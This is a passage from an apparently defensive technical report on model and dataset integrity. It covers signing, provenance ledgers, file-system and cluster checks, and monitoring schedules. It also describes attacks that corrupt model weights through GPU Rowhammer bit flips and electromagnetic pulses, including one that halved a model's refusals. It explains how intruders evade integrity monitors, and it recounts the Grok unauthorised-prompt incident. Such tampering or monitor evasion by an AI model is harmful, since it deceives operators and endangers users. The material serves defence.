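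None of the seven vector databases and libraries that Wanger surveyed had a built-in integrity check for stored vectors. VectorPin would add one, but it can't help if an attacker has the signing key or gets a bad vector signed when it enters the index. Signatures on individual entries also can't show that an entry is missing. If someone deletes the passage containing a company's refund rule, every remaining signature is still valid. To detect the deletion, the operator also needs a commitment to the whole index, such as a Merkle root or a lattice hash.

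### What to record at each step

Telling authorised changes to a dataset from others also takes a record of each step. A useful set of entries would be:

| Step | What to record | Question it can answer later |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | Address, time, digest of what arrived | Has the page changed since? |
| Filtering | Version and settings of the filter, hashes of the kept and dropped records | Did anything else disappear? |
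| Labelling | Label, time, person or program that chose it | Which labels came from a compromised account? |
| Correction | Old and new digests, reason, signer | Was the change permitted? |
| Training | Which records the job used, and in what order | What did this model see? |
| Deletion | Record ID, time, who approved it | Why is this record missing? |

Government agencies give similar advice. CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced joint guidance on 22 May 2025 for US federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure. The guidance, NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), comes from agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends signing the original data and having whoever makes a later revision sign that too, using signatures that quantum computers are not expected to break. If a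 team permanently crops or resizes an image, it should store the result as a new entry and document the change. Before each training run, it should verify the database's certificate, and if that fails, stop the run and audit the database.

The agencies also want an append-only ledger of data changes, so that "no single entity can undetectably manipulate the data". Signing the ledger is not enough to ensure this, because a company that runs the ledger alone and holds the signing key can rewrite the entries and sign them again.

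For datasets made of links, they adopt the defence that Carlini and colleagues proposed, including the rule that download programs should discard whatever fails the check. They add that curators should periodically download the data again and remove or flag anything that has changed. This could save some images that were altered without malicious intent, because a curator who has reviewed the new version can publish a new digest. But one fairly small dataset had 1.8 million altered images, so a program would have to do most of the reviewing.

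Data crawled straight from the web have no approved version to compare with. For such data, NSA and its partners suggest trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many sites, so that an attacker would have to poison many of them. The rule would also discard rare facts and much of what people write in small languages. The agencies advise organisations that can't vet such data not to use them for now. They also recommend asking suppliers to certify that their data contain no known compromised material, but a supplier could meet that standard without looking carefully for problems.

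*Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), is more specific about file formats. C2PA is best known for Content Credentials, which are signed labels on photographs. A dataset in one file gets one credential, usually in a separate file next to it because common dataset formats have no place to embed one. A dataset in many files gets a top-level credential that lists each file's address and digest. A compressed dataset can be listed as an ingredient of the uncompressed one, which links the two even though their bytes differ.

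C2PA also recommends separate credentials for a dataset's training and test sets, and even for the small batches used in sequence during training. It warns that an attacker can poison a model by changing only the order of the data. A lattice hash would miss this because it ignores order, so the training record should list the order or the random seed that produced it. C2PA goes too far in suggesting that separate credentials let outsiders prove that nobody cherry-picked the test data. Outsiders would need access to the data to do the statistical analysis, and a publisher can try many splits and sign only the one that gives the best results.

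### Deletion and the append-only ledger

People may ask a company to delete their data, and NSA and its partners accept that an append-only database may need to have old material removed. A company can delete data and keep its ledger append-only if the ledger never contains the data. The ledger holds only IDs, digests and the entries in the table above, while the records are in ordinary storage. To delete a record, the company erases it from storage and appends a signed entry with the ID, the date, the approval and the new root or lattice hash. The old entries don't change. The old Merkle root can still be used to check the other records, because this requires the deleted record's digest but not its contents.

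That leftover digest can reveal the record. If the record was a ten-digit phone number, anyone can hash all ten billion possibilities and see which one matches. A lattice hash has the same leak in a less obvious form, since subtracting the new hash from the old one gives exactly the row of the deleted record. The usual solution is to hash each record together with a long random value, called a salt, which the company stores with the record and erases with it. Without the salt, guessing is infeasible. A company that has already published unsalted digests can't fix this, because others may have copies of the ledger.

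Deleting the original isn't enough if the company has made a cropped version or an embedding from it. If each derived entry names its parent, a search from inputs to outputs finds these copies and the models trained on them. Erasing a record doesn't remove what a model has learned from it, and afterwards nobody can exactly repeat a training run that used it. The deletion entry is only a signed claim, and it would look the same if the company had kept a backup.

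## Where should integrity be checked, and how often?

Signatures, provenance records and dataset hashes reveal a change only when somebody compares them with the files. An operator has to decide where and how often to do this, and what to do when a comparison fails. CoSAI advises users of a model to verify it at every phase and as close as possible to its use. Exactly where to check depends on cost, technical limits and the attacks an organisation expects.

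### A plan from download to loading

The company with the customer-service model could check it as follows:

| Boundary | What to compare | Who holds the reference | On failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Downloaded files with the publisher's signed manifest | Security team, which lists accepted signers and versions | Block: files stay in a holding area |
| End of training | Code, data and base model that the job loaded with the approved versions | Training platform, out of the job's reach | Block: the platform doesn't sign the result |
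| Registry upload | Uploaded files with the manifest signed after training | Registry service, which uploaders can't edit | Block |
| Promotion to production | The version up for release with the version that passed the tests | Change record with two approvals | Block |
| Cluster admission | Digests and signers in the start request with the company's policy | Platform team | Alert during a trial period, then block |
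| Load from disk | The bytes about to be used with the approved digests | Signed list that the server can't change | Block: fall back to the last approved version |
| Between loads | Stored copies with the same list | Separate monitoring system | Alert |

At the end of training, the platform has no earlier copy of the new weights to compare with, so it can only check the job's inputs and then create the reference digest that all later checks use. CoSAI recommends signing as early as possible because of the insider risk before publication. It also sees value in a second signature at publication, which shows that the model went through the release process. Sigstore suggests building signing into training frameworks, so that the usual command for saving a model also signs it. It also suggests that hubs sign unsigned models on upload, but this is weaker because the signature shows only what the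 hub received.

A model file can have a valid signature at promotion without being the file the team tested. If the team tested the full-precision model and then quantised it, the quantised file has a different digest and has not been tested. The change record should contain the digest of the tested file, and the release tool should reject any file with a different digest.

Blocking a model before release does little harm, because the old version keeps serving customers during the investigation. But if every running server shuts down when its stored copy fails a check, an intruder who can change one byte on each server can stop the whole service. The model already in memory may still be the approved one, so it is usually better to raise an alert and replace the servers one at a time.

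### A file can change after the check

Suppose a server downloads a model at 9:00, verifies it at 9:05 and loads it at 14:00. Anyone who can write to the model's folder has almost five hours to replace a file, and the server will load the replacement. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. CoSAI therefore recommends verifying right after the download and, ideally, again just before loading the model from disk into memory.

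Verifying a file one second before loading it leaves an attacker less time to swap it, but still leaves some. The checking program reads the file and closes it, then the serving program opens the same path and reads the file again. An attacker's program can swap the file between the two reads. To prevent this, the serving program can read the file once into its own memory, hash those bytes, and use the same bytes.

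Many programs map the file into memory rather than reading it all at the start. The operating system then fetches each part from disk when the program first needs it, and may discard that part and fetch it again later. A full check before the program starts doesn't cover bytes the system fetches an hour later.

### Checks in the file system

The Linux kernel can close much of this gap by checking data each time it reads it from disk. *fs-verity*, in the Linux kernel documentation, describes a feature that does this for individual files. When a program turns it on for a file, the kernel builds a Merkle tree over the contents, usually in blocks of 4,096 bytes, and makes the file read-only. The kernel then checks every block it fetches against the tree, and reads of altered data fail. The checks also cover memory-mapped files and blocks that the kernel has discarded and fetched again. The tree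 takes up about 1/127 of the file's size, or 126 megabytes for a 16-gigabyte model.

A program can also get the file's fs-verity digest immediately, however large the file is. At startup, a server can compare this digest with the approved one without reading 16 gigabytes first. However, a damaged block is detected only when the program reads it, which may happen while the server is answering a customer.

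The fs-verity digest differs from the ordinary digest in a model's manifest, so the operator has to link them. The operator should first turn on fs-verity, which freezes the file, then check the frozen file against the signed manifest, and then record its fs-verity digest as approved. If the manifest check came first, the file could change before it was frozen.

On its own, fs-verity detects only accidental damage. An attacker can't edit a protected file but can delete it and replace it with another, protected or not. The kernel can require a valid signature on every protected file, but Linux kernel documentation warns that programs must still check that protection is on. It also warns that somebody can swap one signed file for another. A server that checks only for a valid signature could load last year's model. Copies and restored backups also lose the protection until somebody turns it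 on again.

A related feature, dm-verity, protects a whole read-only volume with one hash tree. This suits a model well because the operator can put the weights, tokenizer, configuration and adapters on one volume and approve a single root digest, which would change if a file were swapped or added. To update the model, the operator builds a new volume and switches to it. The operator can use fs-verity instead for files that must stay on a writable disk.

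The third Linux tool is the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA). Depending on its policy, it records the digests of files as programs open them, or blocks files without a valid signature. It can use fs-verity digests for both. Its list of opened files helps investigators determine what a server loaded.

Files under fs-verity may load more slowly into a GPU. Loading straight from storage usually relies on direct I/O, a way of reading that bypasses the kernel's file cache. Direct I/O doesn't work on these files, so the kernel falls back to ordinary reads. All three features also depend on an intact kernel, because an intruder who controls the kernel can turn them off. This is one reason for measured boot.

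### Refusing unsigned models

A cluster of servers can also block a program from starting if its model fails the company's policy. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs on many servers, starts them in units called pods. Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* presents an add-on, then in alpha, that inserts a small program into each newly created pod with a certain label. This program verifies the model's signature and the signer's identity before the main program starts. If verification fails, the pod doesn't start.

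Sigstore overstates the protection when it says this ensures that "only verified models are ever executed". The small program finishes before the main program reads the model from the same storage, so anyone else who can write to that storage can change the model in between. If the main program crashes a week later, Kubernetes normally restarts it without repeating the check.

The label is another weak point. A developer who forgets it gets no check, and adding it to a running pod has no effect until someone recreates the pod. Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller* documents a tool with a similar default, which checks only namespaces (sections of a cluster) that have opted in. Administrators can reverse this setting so that the tool checks every namespace that hasn't opted out. This is safer because if someone forgets a label, the pod won't start, and somebody will notice.

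Mikhalev (2026), in *AI-BOM at Admission*, describes a stricter policy that he built for a cluster with no connection to the internet. A pod may use a model only if:

- the model comes from the cluster's internal registry, and the request names it by digest;
- the operator's key has signed the model;
- the same key has signed a bill of materials for it;
- that bill declares an Apache 2.0 or MIT licence.

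The cluster rejected one model with a valid signature because its bill of materials declared version 3 of the GPL, which the policy doesn't allow. Mikhalev tests the policy daily and after every change with seven pods, one that the cluster must admit and six that it must reject, each for the right reason. These tests are worth copying because, without them, a broken check looks the same as one that has received no bad models. As printed, however, his rule requires only that at least one model in the bill have an allowed licence, so a bill that lists one model under MIT and another under the GPL would pass.

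Such policies are probably still rare. In their conference talk *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, Red Hat engineers Ayushi and Sharma (2026) say that AI models are almost never signed and verified. They also say that verification still breaks for quantised models and models merged with adapters, among other cases.

### What a six-hour interval misses

Suppose somebody changes a file at a random moment and leaves it changed. If the time between checks is *T*, the next check comes *T*/2 later on average and *T* later at most. With checks every six hours, the company detects a lasting change after three hours on average and six at most.

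If the intruder restores the file after a time *d* shorter than *T*, the probability that a check falls within that time and detects the change is *d*/*T*. For a 30-minute change, this is 0.5/6, or 1/12. An intruder could make eight such changes and still have about an even chance that no check detects any of them.

These figures assume that the intruder doesn't know the schedule. An intruder who knows it can change the file just after a check and restore it before the next. The company can instead check at a random moment within each six-hour period. The chance of seeing a 30-minute change then stays at about 1/12 whenever the change happens, unless the intruder can watch for the check. However, the mean delay rises to 3.5 hours and the worst case to almost 12.

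The more often a server checks a model, the more data it has to read. If it checks a 16-gigabyte model four times a day, it reads 64 gigabytes. Checking every 30 minutes, which would catch every change that lasts at least 30 minutes, raises that to 768 gigabytes a day. To reduce the mean detection delay to one minute, the server would have to read 11.5 terabytes a day.

Checks that respond to events do better for less work:

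| When the check runs | Lasting change | 30-minute change | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 6 hours | Found after 3 hours on average | Found with probability 1/12 | Most short changes |
| On every write | Found within seconds | Found within seconds | Disk faults and writes from outside the operating system |
| On every load | Found at the next load, before use | Found if a server loads the file in that time | Changes in memory after loading |

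A check on every load ignores a brief change that no server loads, but such a change never reaches a customer. For a server that loads its model once a week, this check reads 16 gigabytes a week, a small fraction of what the six-hour schedule needs. (Checking the model once it is in the accelerator's memory is a separate problem.)

Periodic checks are still useful for files that servers seldom load, such as a model's backup copy, because they let the operator find a bad block before the servers need the file.

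### Update or intrusion?

A monitor can recognise an authorised update only if the approval reaches it before the new file does. An approved change record should name the asset, its old and new digests, the servers concerned, the period in which the change may happen and the people who approved it. When the monitor finds a new digest, it looks for a matching record:

- If the digest, server and time all match, the change is an approved update.
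- If the digest belongs to an older approved version, the server may have missed an update, or somebody may be replaying a model with a known fault.
- If no record contains the digest, the file is corrupt or the change is unauthorised.

Under two-person approval, the person who requests a change can't also approve it. An intruder then needs two accounts, provided that the accounts belong to different people and neither person can reset the other's password. The approver also needs something to examine, which can be the edited lines if the change is to a prompt. Nobody can read weights, so for those the approver has to examine the provenance record and the test results.

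The people and programs that deploy models must not be able to edit the monitor's reference digests, schedule or alert settings. Otherwise an intruder with a deployment account can replace the model and its reference digest together. The monitor should also raise an alert when a server stops reporting, since an intruder may find it easier to stop the checking program than to get an altered model past it.

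Most alerts will have harmless causes. A new model may arrive a minute before its change record, a program may write a cache file into the model's folder, or a download may stop halfway. Suppose 1,000 servers each run four checks a day, and one check in 1,000 fails for reasons like these. That makes four false alarms a day, or 1,460 a year. If one real intrusion also triggers an alert that year, staff who are used to dismissing false alarms could easily dismiss it too.

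The company can prevent many false alarms by publishing the change record before the file and keeping caches and logs out of the model's folder. During a gradual update, the monitor has to accept both the old and new digests. The old digest should expire when the update ends, or an intruder can put the old model back without triggering an alarm.

### After an alert

The first step is quarantine. The operator blocks further loads of the suspect digest and stops sending customers to the affected server, but keeps its disk and logs, because reinstalling the server at once would destroy the best evidence of how the change happened.

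Comparing the suspect file with the approved one often narrows down the cause. A single flipped bit suggests a hardware fault, while a truncated file suggests a failed copy. The same unapproved digest on several servers practically rules out random disk faults and makes a bad release or an attack more likely.

The operator keeps the service running by rolling back to the last approved version, from storage that the suspected account couldn't write to. If the team tested the prompt, adapter, index and weights as a set, the operator should roll them back together. If the suspect file has a valid company signature, somebody may have misused the signing key or account, and the company has to secure the key or account first.

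The company then uses the provenance records to find the models that came from the altered file, and withdraws or retests them. It also needs to know which answers the altered model gave. If the server logs the digests of the weights, prompt and index with each answer, the company can find the affected customers directly. Without such a log, it has to treat every answer since the last successful load check as doubtful.

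### An uncovered prompt: Grok in May 2025

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa on X. Neowin quotes xAI as saying that someone made an unauthorised change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 in the morning on 14 May. According to the company's statement in IT-Online, the change "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and broke internal rules. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the change had bypassed xAI's review process. The company did not name the person.

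The change didn't touch the weights, so a signature on them would have remained valid. The server could have protected the prompt by comparing its hash with the approved digest before every answer, since hashing a few kilobytes of text takes microseconds. If the prompt contains today's date or a user's name, the server can hash the fixed template instead. A review process alone doesn't protect against someone who can edit the live prompt without review.

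xAI responded by publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, promising further checks on employees' changes and setting up a round-the-clock team to watch for bad answers that automated systems miss. Publication lets outsiders examine the prompts, but they can't tell whether the published version is the one in use. The team can react only after Grok has given a bad answer.

The Decoder (2025) notes that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February. Grok had meanwhile questioned the death toll of the Holocaust, and xAI had not clarified whether the May change was responsible. Logging the prompt's digest with each answer would have shown whether the altered prompt was in use when Grok gave that answer. The public has only xAI's word that the change was unauthorised. If another party had held signed change records, it could have confirmed that nobody had approved the change.

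### What European law and standards require

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, providers must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to the poisoning of training data and pre-trained components. The article also calls for resilience to errors and faults, which would include a corrupted weight file. It doesn't mention signatures, digests or how often to check. The phrase "third parties" doesn't clearly cover insiders, but the article's general cybersecurity duty isn't limited to attacks by third parties.

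These duties don't apply yet. European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act after delays in preparing technical standards and national supervision. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), the high-risk rules now apply from two fixed dates:

- 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure;
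- 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the same dates and adds that providers who follow the official standards, once these appear, can presume that they comply. Until then, it is uncertain whether Article 15 will require signed models. Legal 500 explains that systems on the market before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An ordinary customer-service model probably isn't high-risk.

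The more specific *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards body ETSI, sets out 13 principles. They include tracking and protecting assets, securing the supply chain, and documenting data, models and prompts, so the standard covers the kind of asset that xAI left exposed. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards. It does not apply to academic systems built only for research.

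The trade publication AI News reports that the standard requires developers to supply cryptographic hashes of model components, and recovery plans that can restore a "known good state" after an attack. Operators who use poorly documented components have to justify the choice and record the risks. A state counts as known good only if someone recorded its digest before the attack.

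## Can a model be checked while it is running?

The checks described so far end once the weights are in the accelerator's memory. A server may then use that copy for weeks. If something alters the copy, the file on disk stays intact, so hashing the file again does not detect the change.

Software is the most obvious cause of changes to a running model's weights. A serving program can write to its own weights, as it does when it merges an adapter, so an intruder who controls the program can too. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (Spoczynski and Melara, 2025) also lists memory errors in GPU programs and malicious devices that write to GPU memory without going through the CPU. Memory cells also sometimes flip a bit on their own, and an attacker can cause such flips without write permission.

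Only part of the memory can be compared with a reference. Weights should stay the same from one answer to the next, but the intermediate results for each customer's question change constantly, so there can be no approved digest for them.

### Flipping bits in GPU memory

Memory chips store bits as small electric charges arranged in rows. The charges leak, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program accesses one row over and over, which makes the neighbouring rows leak faster, and a bit there may flip before the next refresh. Researchers have studied Rowhammer on ordinary computer memory for more than a decade.

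Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to make the Rowhammer attack, which flips bits in memory, work on a separate graphics card, NVIDIA's RTX A6000. They found only eight flips in the four memory banks they attacked, but those were enough to ruin a model. The attack assumes that attacker and victim take turns on a shared card, and that the attacker can arrange for the victim's weights to land on a memory cell whose bit can be flipped. In the 16-bit format they used, flipping the highest exponent bit from 0 to 1 multiplies a typical weight by 65,536, so 0.01 becomes about 655. One such flip cut the average accuracy of five image classifiers from 71.26% to 0.08%, which is no better than guessing among 1,000 categories. The 0.08% figure uses the worst result from 50 attempts on each model, but eight attempts were usually enough. Flips in less significant bits lowered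 accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

An operator could notice such a collapse by running a few test images through the model. A targeted change, such as a backdoor, would be harder to notice, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier research that planted backdoors by flipping bits.

Other attacks on the same card followed within about a year. Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, compare them:

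| Attack | Card | Bit flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor | A5000 | 377,552 |

The GPUThor figures are extrapolated from four banks per card, and sources differ on the counts for older attacks. TechRadar's *Rowhammer attacks have crossed into GPUs and threaten full system control* reports 129 flips per bank for GDDRHammer, while the GPUThor paper reports 94.8. Neither uncertainty matters much compared with the several-thousandfold increase since GPUHammer.

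The later attacks also had a more useful target. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes flipping bits in the GPU's page tables, which record where each program's data are in memory. This can give an ordinary program read and write access to all of the GPU's memory. The attacker can then overwrite any weight with any value, regardless of where the weak cells are.

So far, Rowhammer attacks have been shown to work on only some GPUs. GPUHammer produced no flips on an RTX 3080 or an A100, and GPUThor produced none on the newer GDDR6 cards tested or on those with HBM, the stacked memory in most data-centre GPUs. The GPUThor paper argues only that the A100's error correction would not stop an attacker who managed to flip three bits together. TecnoAndroid's *GPUThor, l’attacco che aggira l’ECC delle GPU NVIDIA* goes further, saying that the technique remains practical on the A100. Sims wrote in *New Rowhammer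 attack can grant kernel-level control on Nvidia workstation GPUs* that nobody had reported Rowhammer attacks outside research.

### How much does error-correcting memory help?

Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra check bits with the data. On these cards it can repair one flipped bit in each 16 bytes and detect two. Three flips may go undetected, or the hardware may "repair" them to a wrong value. ECC is optional on the A6000, where Lin and colleagues measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs and cite a memory loss of 6.5%. ECC would have stopped GPUHammer. Sims reports that it could only slow GDDRHammer, but the GPUThor paper says it was effective against all the earlier GPU attacks.

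ECC doesn't fully stop GPUThor. With ECC off, the researchers found 387 places on four cards where two bits flipped within the same 16 bytes, and two places where three did. With ECC on, they caused about one uncorrectable error an hour on the A6000. They also found one silent corruption, which is worse for integrity because the GPU keeps using the wrong data.

When the GPU detects an uncorrectable error, it stops every program on the card. This protects the answers but gives an attacker a way to keep the service down. Lin and colleagues estimate that such an attack could cause about five and a half hours of downtime a day. The GPU also takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the programs, and they can use the corrupted data in the meantime.

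An administrator can watch how many errors the GPU corrects and how many faulty memory rows it replaces with spares, since a sudden rise in either may indicate hammering. But the error counter largely stops after a few thousand errors, and the GPU replaces a row only after detecting an uncorrectable error, so silent corruption does not trigger a replacement. An attacker can also read the error counter to find weak cells.

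In September 2026, TechRadar's *Another Rowhammer attack has been detected* reported that there was no patch for GPUThor. According to TecnoAndroid, NVIDIA's notice of 21 August recommends combining ECC with isolation. For a company that rents out GPUs, isolation is probably the more useful of the two, because GPUHammer needs the attacker's and victim's data in the same memory bank. That can't happen if each customer has a whole card or a separate section of its memory. An intruder's program on the company's own server could still hammer the card.

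### One fault at start-up

An attacker with physical access to a machine doesn't need to run a program on it. In *FATCAT*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) removed the heatsink from a small NVIDIA computer that controlled a robot arm, then held a coil near the chip. As the software copied the model's weights into memory, the coil emitted a single 80-nanosecond electromagnetic pulse.

They did this for 163 loads, and 17% ended with corrupted weights. More than half of the corrupted models produced invalid numbers, which the robot's standard software detects. A third produced valid but wild movements, with planned joint positions off by 106 to 192 degrees. In the most extreme case, the pulse garbled a block of eight weights that had all been smaller than 0.05, and one became −24,768.

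The robot misbehaved until someone shut it down, because its software loads the weights only once. The file on disk was correct throughout. The computer also encrypted its memory, but encryption with no integrity check turns a small error into 16 bytes of random data and doesn't reveal the fault.

A language model can fail less visibly. On a second NVIDIA board, a pulse during loading cut a model's refusals of harmful requests by about half or more.

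Hashing the weights in memory once, after loading and before the arm moves, would catch these lasting faults. It would not catch a pulse that garbles a single read during use, because the stored weights are still correct afterwards. In the experiments, such a pulse disturbed one short sequence of movements, and the arm recovered within about two seconds. Two seconds can be long enough to hurt someone, and in one recorded episode the arm lunged toward a hand reaching into its box.

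### Hashing on the accelerator

Sentry, the system by Gan and Ghodsi, hashes the weights on the GPU, which is faster than copying them back to the CPU and hashing them there. It divides the weights into blocks of 8,192 bytes, gives each block to a different GPU thread and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree.

Sentry can return one digest for the whole model or add one for each layer. Layer digests show which layers changed, so a company can also use them to confirm that fine-tuning did not change the frozen layers. They take longer to compute for models with many small layers, because each layer gives the GPU less work to do in parallel. The fastest version reads the layers where they already are in memory and needs only 54 megabytes of extra space for a model of 8.6 gigabytes. A simpler version first copies all the layers into one continuous block, which doubles the memory needed.

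Sentry's threat model covers tampering at any point before the weights reach GPU memory and assumes that the machine running the check is secure. It therefore excludes both GPUHammer and an intruder on the server. An operator could run the same hash again later, but the researchers tested Sentry as a check at loading.

The largest reported speedup for models is 269 times, for GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, using the hash function SHA-3. The baseline is Sigstore's method with Python's standard hashing library on a CPU, which hashes the model as one sequential stream. Part of the gain comes from hashing in parallel, which the test's 64-core CPU could also do to some extent. With SHA-256, for which modern CPUs have special instructions, the speedup was between 1.1 and 30 times on the same GPU and reached 52 times on an A100.

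Sentry uses lattice hashing for datasets because training shuffles the records. The speedup of 180 times for datasets covers only what the paper calls "time critical phases". The whole process of loading, checking and preparing the data ran up to 27 times faster for a set of small images and 10 times faster for a set of texts, and part of that gain comes from also moving the preparation to the GPU. The test machine's GPUDirect ran in a compatibility mode that passes data through CPU memory, so the experiments did not test the direct path from storage that Sentry is meant to protect.

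An in-memory check needs its own reference digests. Many servers convert weights while loading them, for example to a format with fewer bits, or split them across several GPUs. The digests in the publisher's manifest then no longer match the weights in memory. The operator can load the verified file on a clean machine with the same software and record digests of the weights in memory there. Gan and Ghodsi got identical digests on four types of GPU, but they hashed the same weights each time. If the conversion rounds differently on another type of GPU, that type needs separate reference digests.

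### What the Intel framework shows

Spoczynski and Melara of Intel Labs propose a similar system for large models. They wrote SHA-256 and SHA-384 programs for Intel GPUs and connected them to PyTorch and to Atlas, Intel's framework for provenance records. They say this cuts the time to verify a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

The paper gives no benchmark for its claim of less than a millisecond per gigabyte, and its "Performance Results" section is empty. That speed would require reading more than a terabyte per second. By the paper's own figures, the fastest GPU memory can deliver up to three terabytes per second, but the connection from the CPU delivers only 32 gigabytes per second. At best, the claim could be true for weights already in GPU memory.

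The security claims also mostly describe future capabilities. The framework is supposed to close the gap between checking a model and using it, but the published PyTorch example reads the file, hashes it and then loads it from disk again, so an attacker could swap the file between the two reads. The paper's table lists hardware attestation and tamper-proof verification as features that must wait for Intel's TDX Connect, which extends a protected environment from the CPU to the GPU. The paper makes a reasonable case for checking weights on the processor that uses them, but Sentry provides better evidence that this kind of checking is fast.

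### Checking a random sample

A 70-billion-parameter model at 16 bits per weight takes up 140 gigabytes, or 140,000 blocks of one megabyte. A server can hash a few random blocks instead of all of them and compare the results with a signed list of digests, which takes up only 4.5 megabytes.

The odds follow the same pattern as when a verifier re-derives random blocks of a quantised model. With *N* blocks, *m* of them changed, and a comparatively small number *k* checked, the probability of finding a change is about

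*P* = 1 − (1 − *m*/*N*)^*k*

With 1,000 changed blocks, each check misses with probability 139/140. After *k* checks, the probability that all have missed is (139/140)^*k*, which falls to 5% at about 420 checks. With only one changed block, the probability of finding it is exactly *k*/*N*, so the server has to check 95% of the model:

| Changed blocks | Random checks for a 95% chance | Data to hash |
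|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 420 | 0.4 GB |
| 100 | about 4,100 | 4.1 GB |
| 10 | about 36,000 | 36 GB |
| 1 | 133,000 | 133 GB |

Sampling works well against somebody who replaces the model, because ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights changes nearly every block and a handful of checks would reveal the swap. It is a poor defense against the attacks in this section, which change very little of the model. GPUHammer needed one changed bit, and the corrupted robot models had at most six garbled blocks of 16 bytes each. A server that hashed 420 random blocks would have a 0.3% chance of finding a single flipped bit.

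Repeating the check helps if the change lasts. At 420 random blocks a minute, the server would need more than 16 hours to have a 95% chance of finding one changed block. If it checked all the blocks in order at the same pace, it would find the changed block within about five and a half hours. But an attacker who knows the order can restore a block just before its turn. The server can reduce this risk by shuffling the order before each round.

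Sampling may not save much time. Hashing GPT2-XL on the CPU took up to 26 seconds, depending on the hash function. If that is the SHA-3 time, Sentry's speedup cuts it to about a tenth of a second. A 140-gigabyte model is 16 times as large and would need between one and two seconds of GPU time if the time grows in proportion to size. A full check every hour would then use less than 0.1% of the GPU's time. Nobody seems to have published such a measurement for a model of this size, and customers might notice the pause. But the estimate suggests that operators should measure how long a full check takes before they settle for a sample.

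### Cheaper checksums and critical layers

A server can also save time by using a simpler function than a cryptographic hash. A plain sum of all the bytes takes very little computation and catches any single flipped bit, but an attacker can easily evade it by making changes that cancel out. If three bytes are 12, 7 and 30, an attacker can raise the first to 22 and lower the third to 20, and the sum is still 49. More elaborate error-detecting codes such as CRC catch nearly all accidental damage, but anyone who can write to memory can similarly adjust other bytes to keep the code the same.

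How much this matters depends on the attacker. An attacker using GPUHammer can flip only a few bits, in locations determined by the chip, and would need great luck to find a second flip that cancels the first in the checksum. One with the write access described in *GPUBreach* can change as many bytes as necessary to make the checksum match. A checksum that depends on a secret key would stop that attacker too, provided that the key is stored somewhere he can't reach, which rules out the same GPU memory.

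Horvath and colleagues also suggest reducing the work by checking only the layers that matter most for safety, such as certain "down-projection" matrices that their analysis linked to a language model's refusals. In their own robot experiments, several of the dangerous faults were in down-projection matrices, but the one that caused the largest error was in the output projection of an attention layer. Checking only the down-projection matrices would have missed that fault. An attacker who knows which layers the server checks can also look for a harmful change in the others.

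It is safer to use a list of critical layers to decide which layers to check most often. The server could check those layers every few minutes and the whole model every hour. Horvath and colleagues also propose hashing while the processor is idle, which is more suitable for a robot that waits between tasks than for a busy server.

### Who checks the checker?

On most servers, a program on the CPU starts the hash on the GPU, receives the result and compares it with the reference. An intruder with administrator rights can replace that program with one that always reports success. Running the hash on the GPU doesn't prevent this, because the intruder controls the software that gives the GPU its instructions.

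The company can move the comparison to a separate machine, which holds the reference digests and picks the blocks at random. That machine also sends a new random number that the server has to include in each hash, so the server can't reuse old answers or prepare new ones in advance.

The intruder can still keep a clean copy of the weights and hash it whenever a request for a hash arrives, while customers get answers from the altered copy. A correct reply shows that the server has access to the right weights but not that it uses them. A second full copy takes up 140 gigabytes, but the intruder can leave it on disk and read only the requested blocks. A strict time limit for replies makes this harder if the disk is much slower than GPU memory. But the limit has to allow for ordinary delays on a busy server, and caching a few blocks in memory may be enough to meet it.

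Sentry avoids the problem by assuming that the machine can be trusted. Gan and Ghodsi suggest relaxing that assumption by running the checker in a trusted execution environment, which would have to cover the GPU as well. Their signing design also copies the private key into GPU memory. *GPUBreach* describes how an unprivileged program can read that memory on an A6000, the card they used for most of their tests. A company that signs models this way should do it on a machine that runs nobody else's programs.

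If a check fails on a server the company still trusts, the immediate remedy is to reload the weights from a verified file, which replaces the corrupted copy. Operators who can't check memory can restart their servers on a schedule, which limits how long a fault lasts but doesn't reveal that it happened. A restart doesn't remove an intruder or repair a weak memory cell. If the same block fails again after reloading, the operator should take the card out of service.

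## What does an independently held log add to a signature?

The checks described so far all compare a file with a signed record, such as a manifest or a list of approved digests. Two kinds of fraud can pass these checks. First, someone who steals a publisher's key can sign an altered model and give it to a single customer. That customer's check passes, everyone else gets the genuine model, and the publisher never learns about the second signature. Second, an organisation that holds its own signing key can rewrite its records, for example by adding a backdated approval, and sign them again.

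Both frauds work because nobody outside sees the signature or has a copy of the old record. A transparency log is an append-only public record designed to let outsiders detect removed or rewritten entries. If users accept a signature only with proof that the log contains it, the thief can't use the stolen key without leaving a public trace.

### Tree heads and proofs

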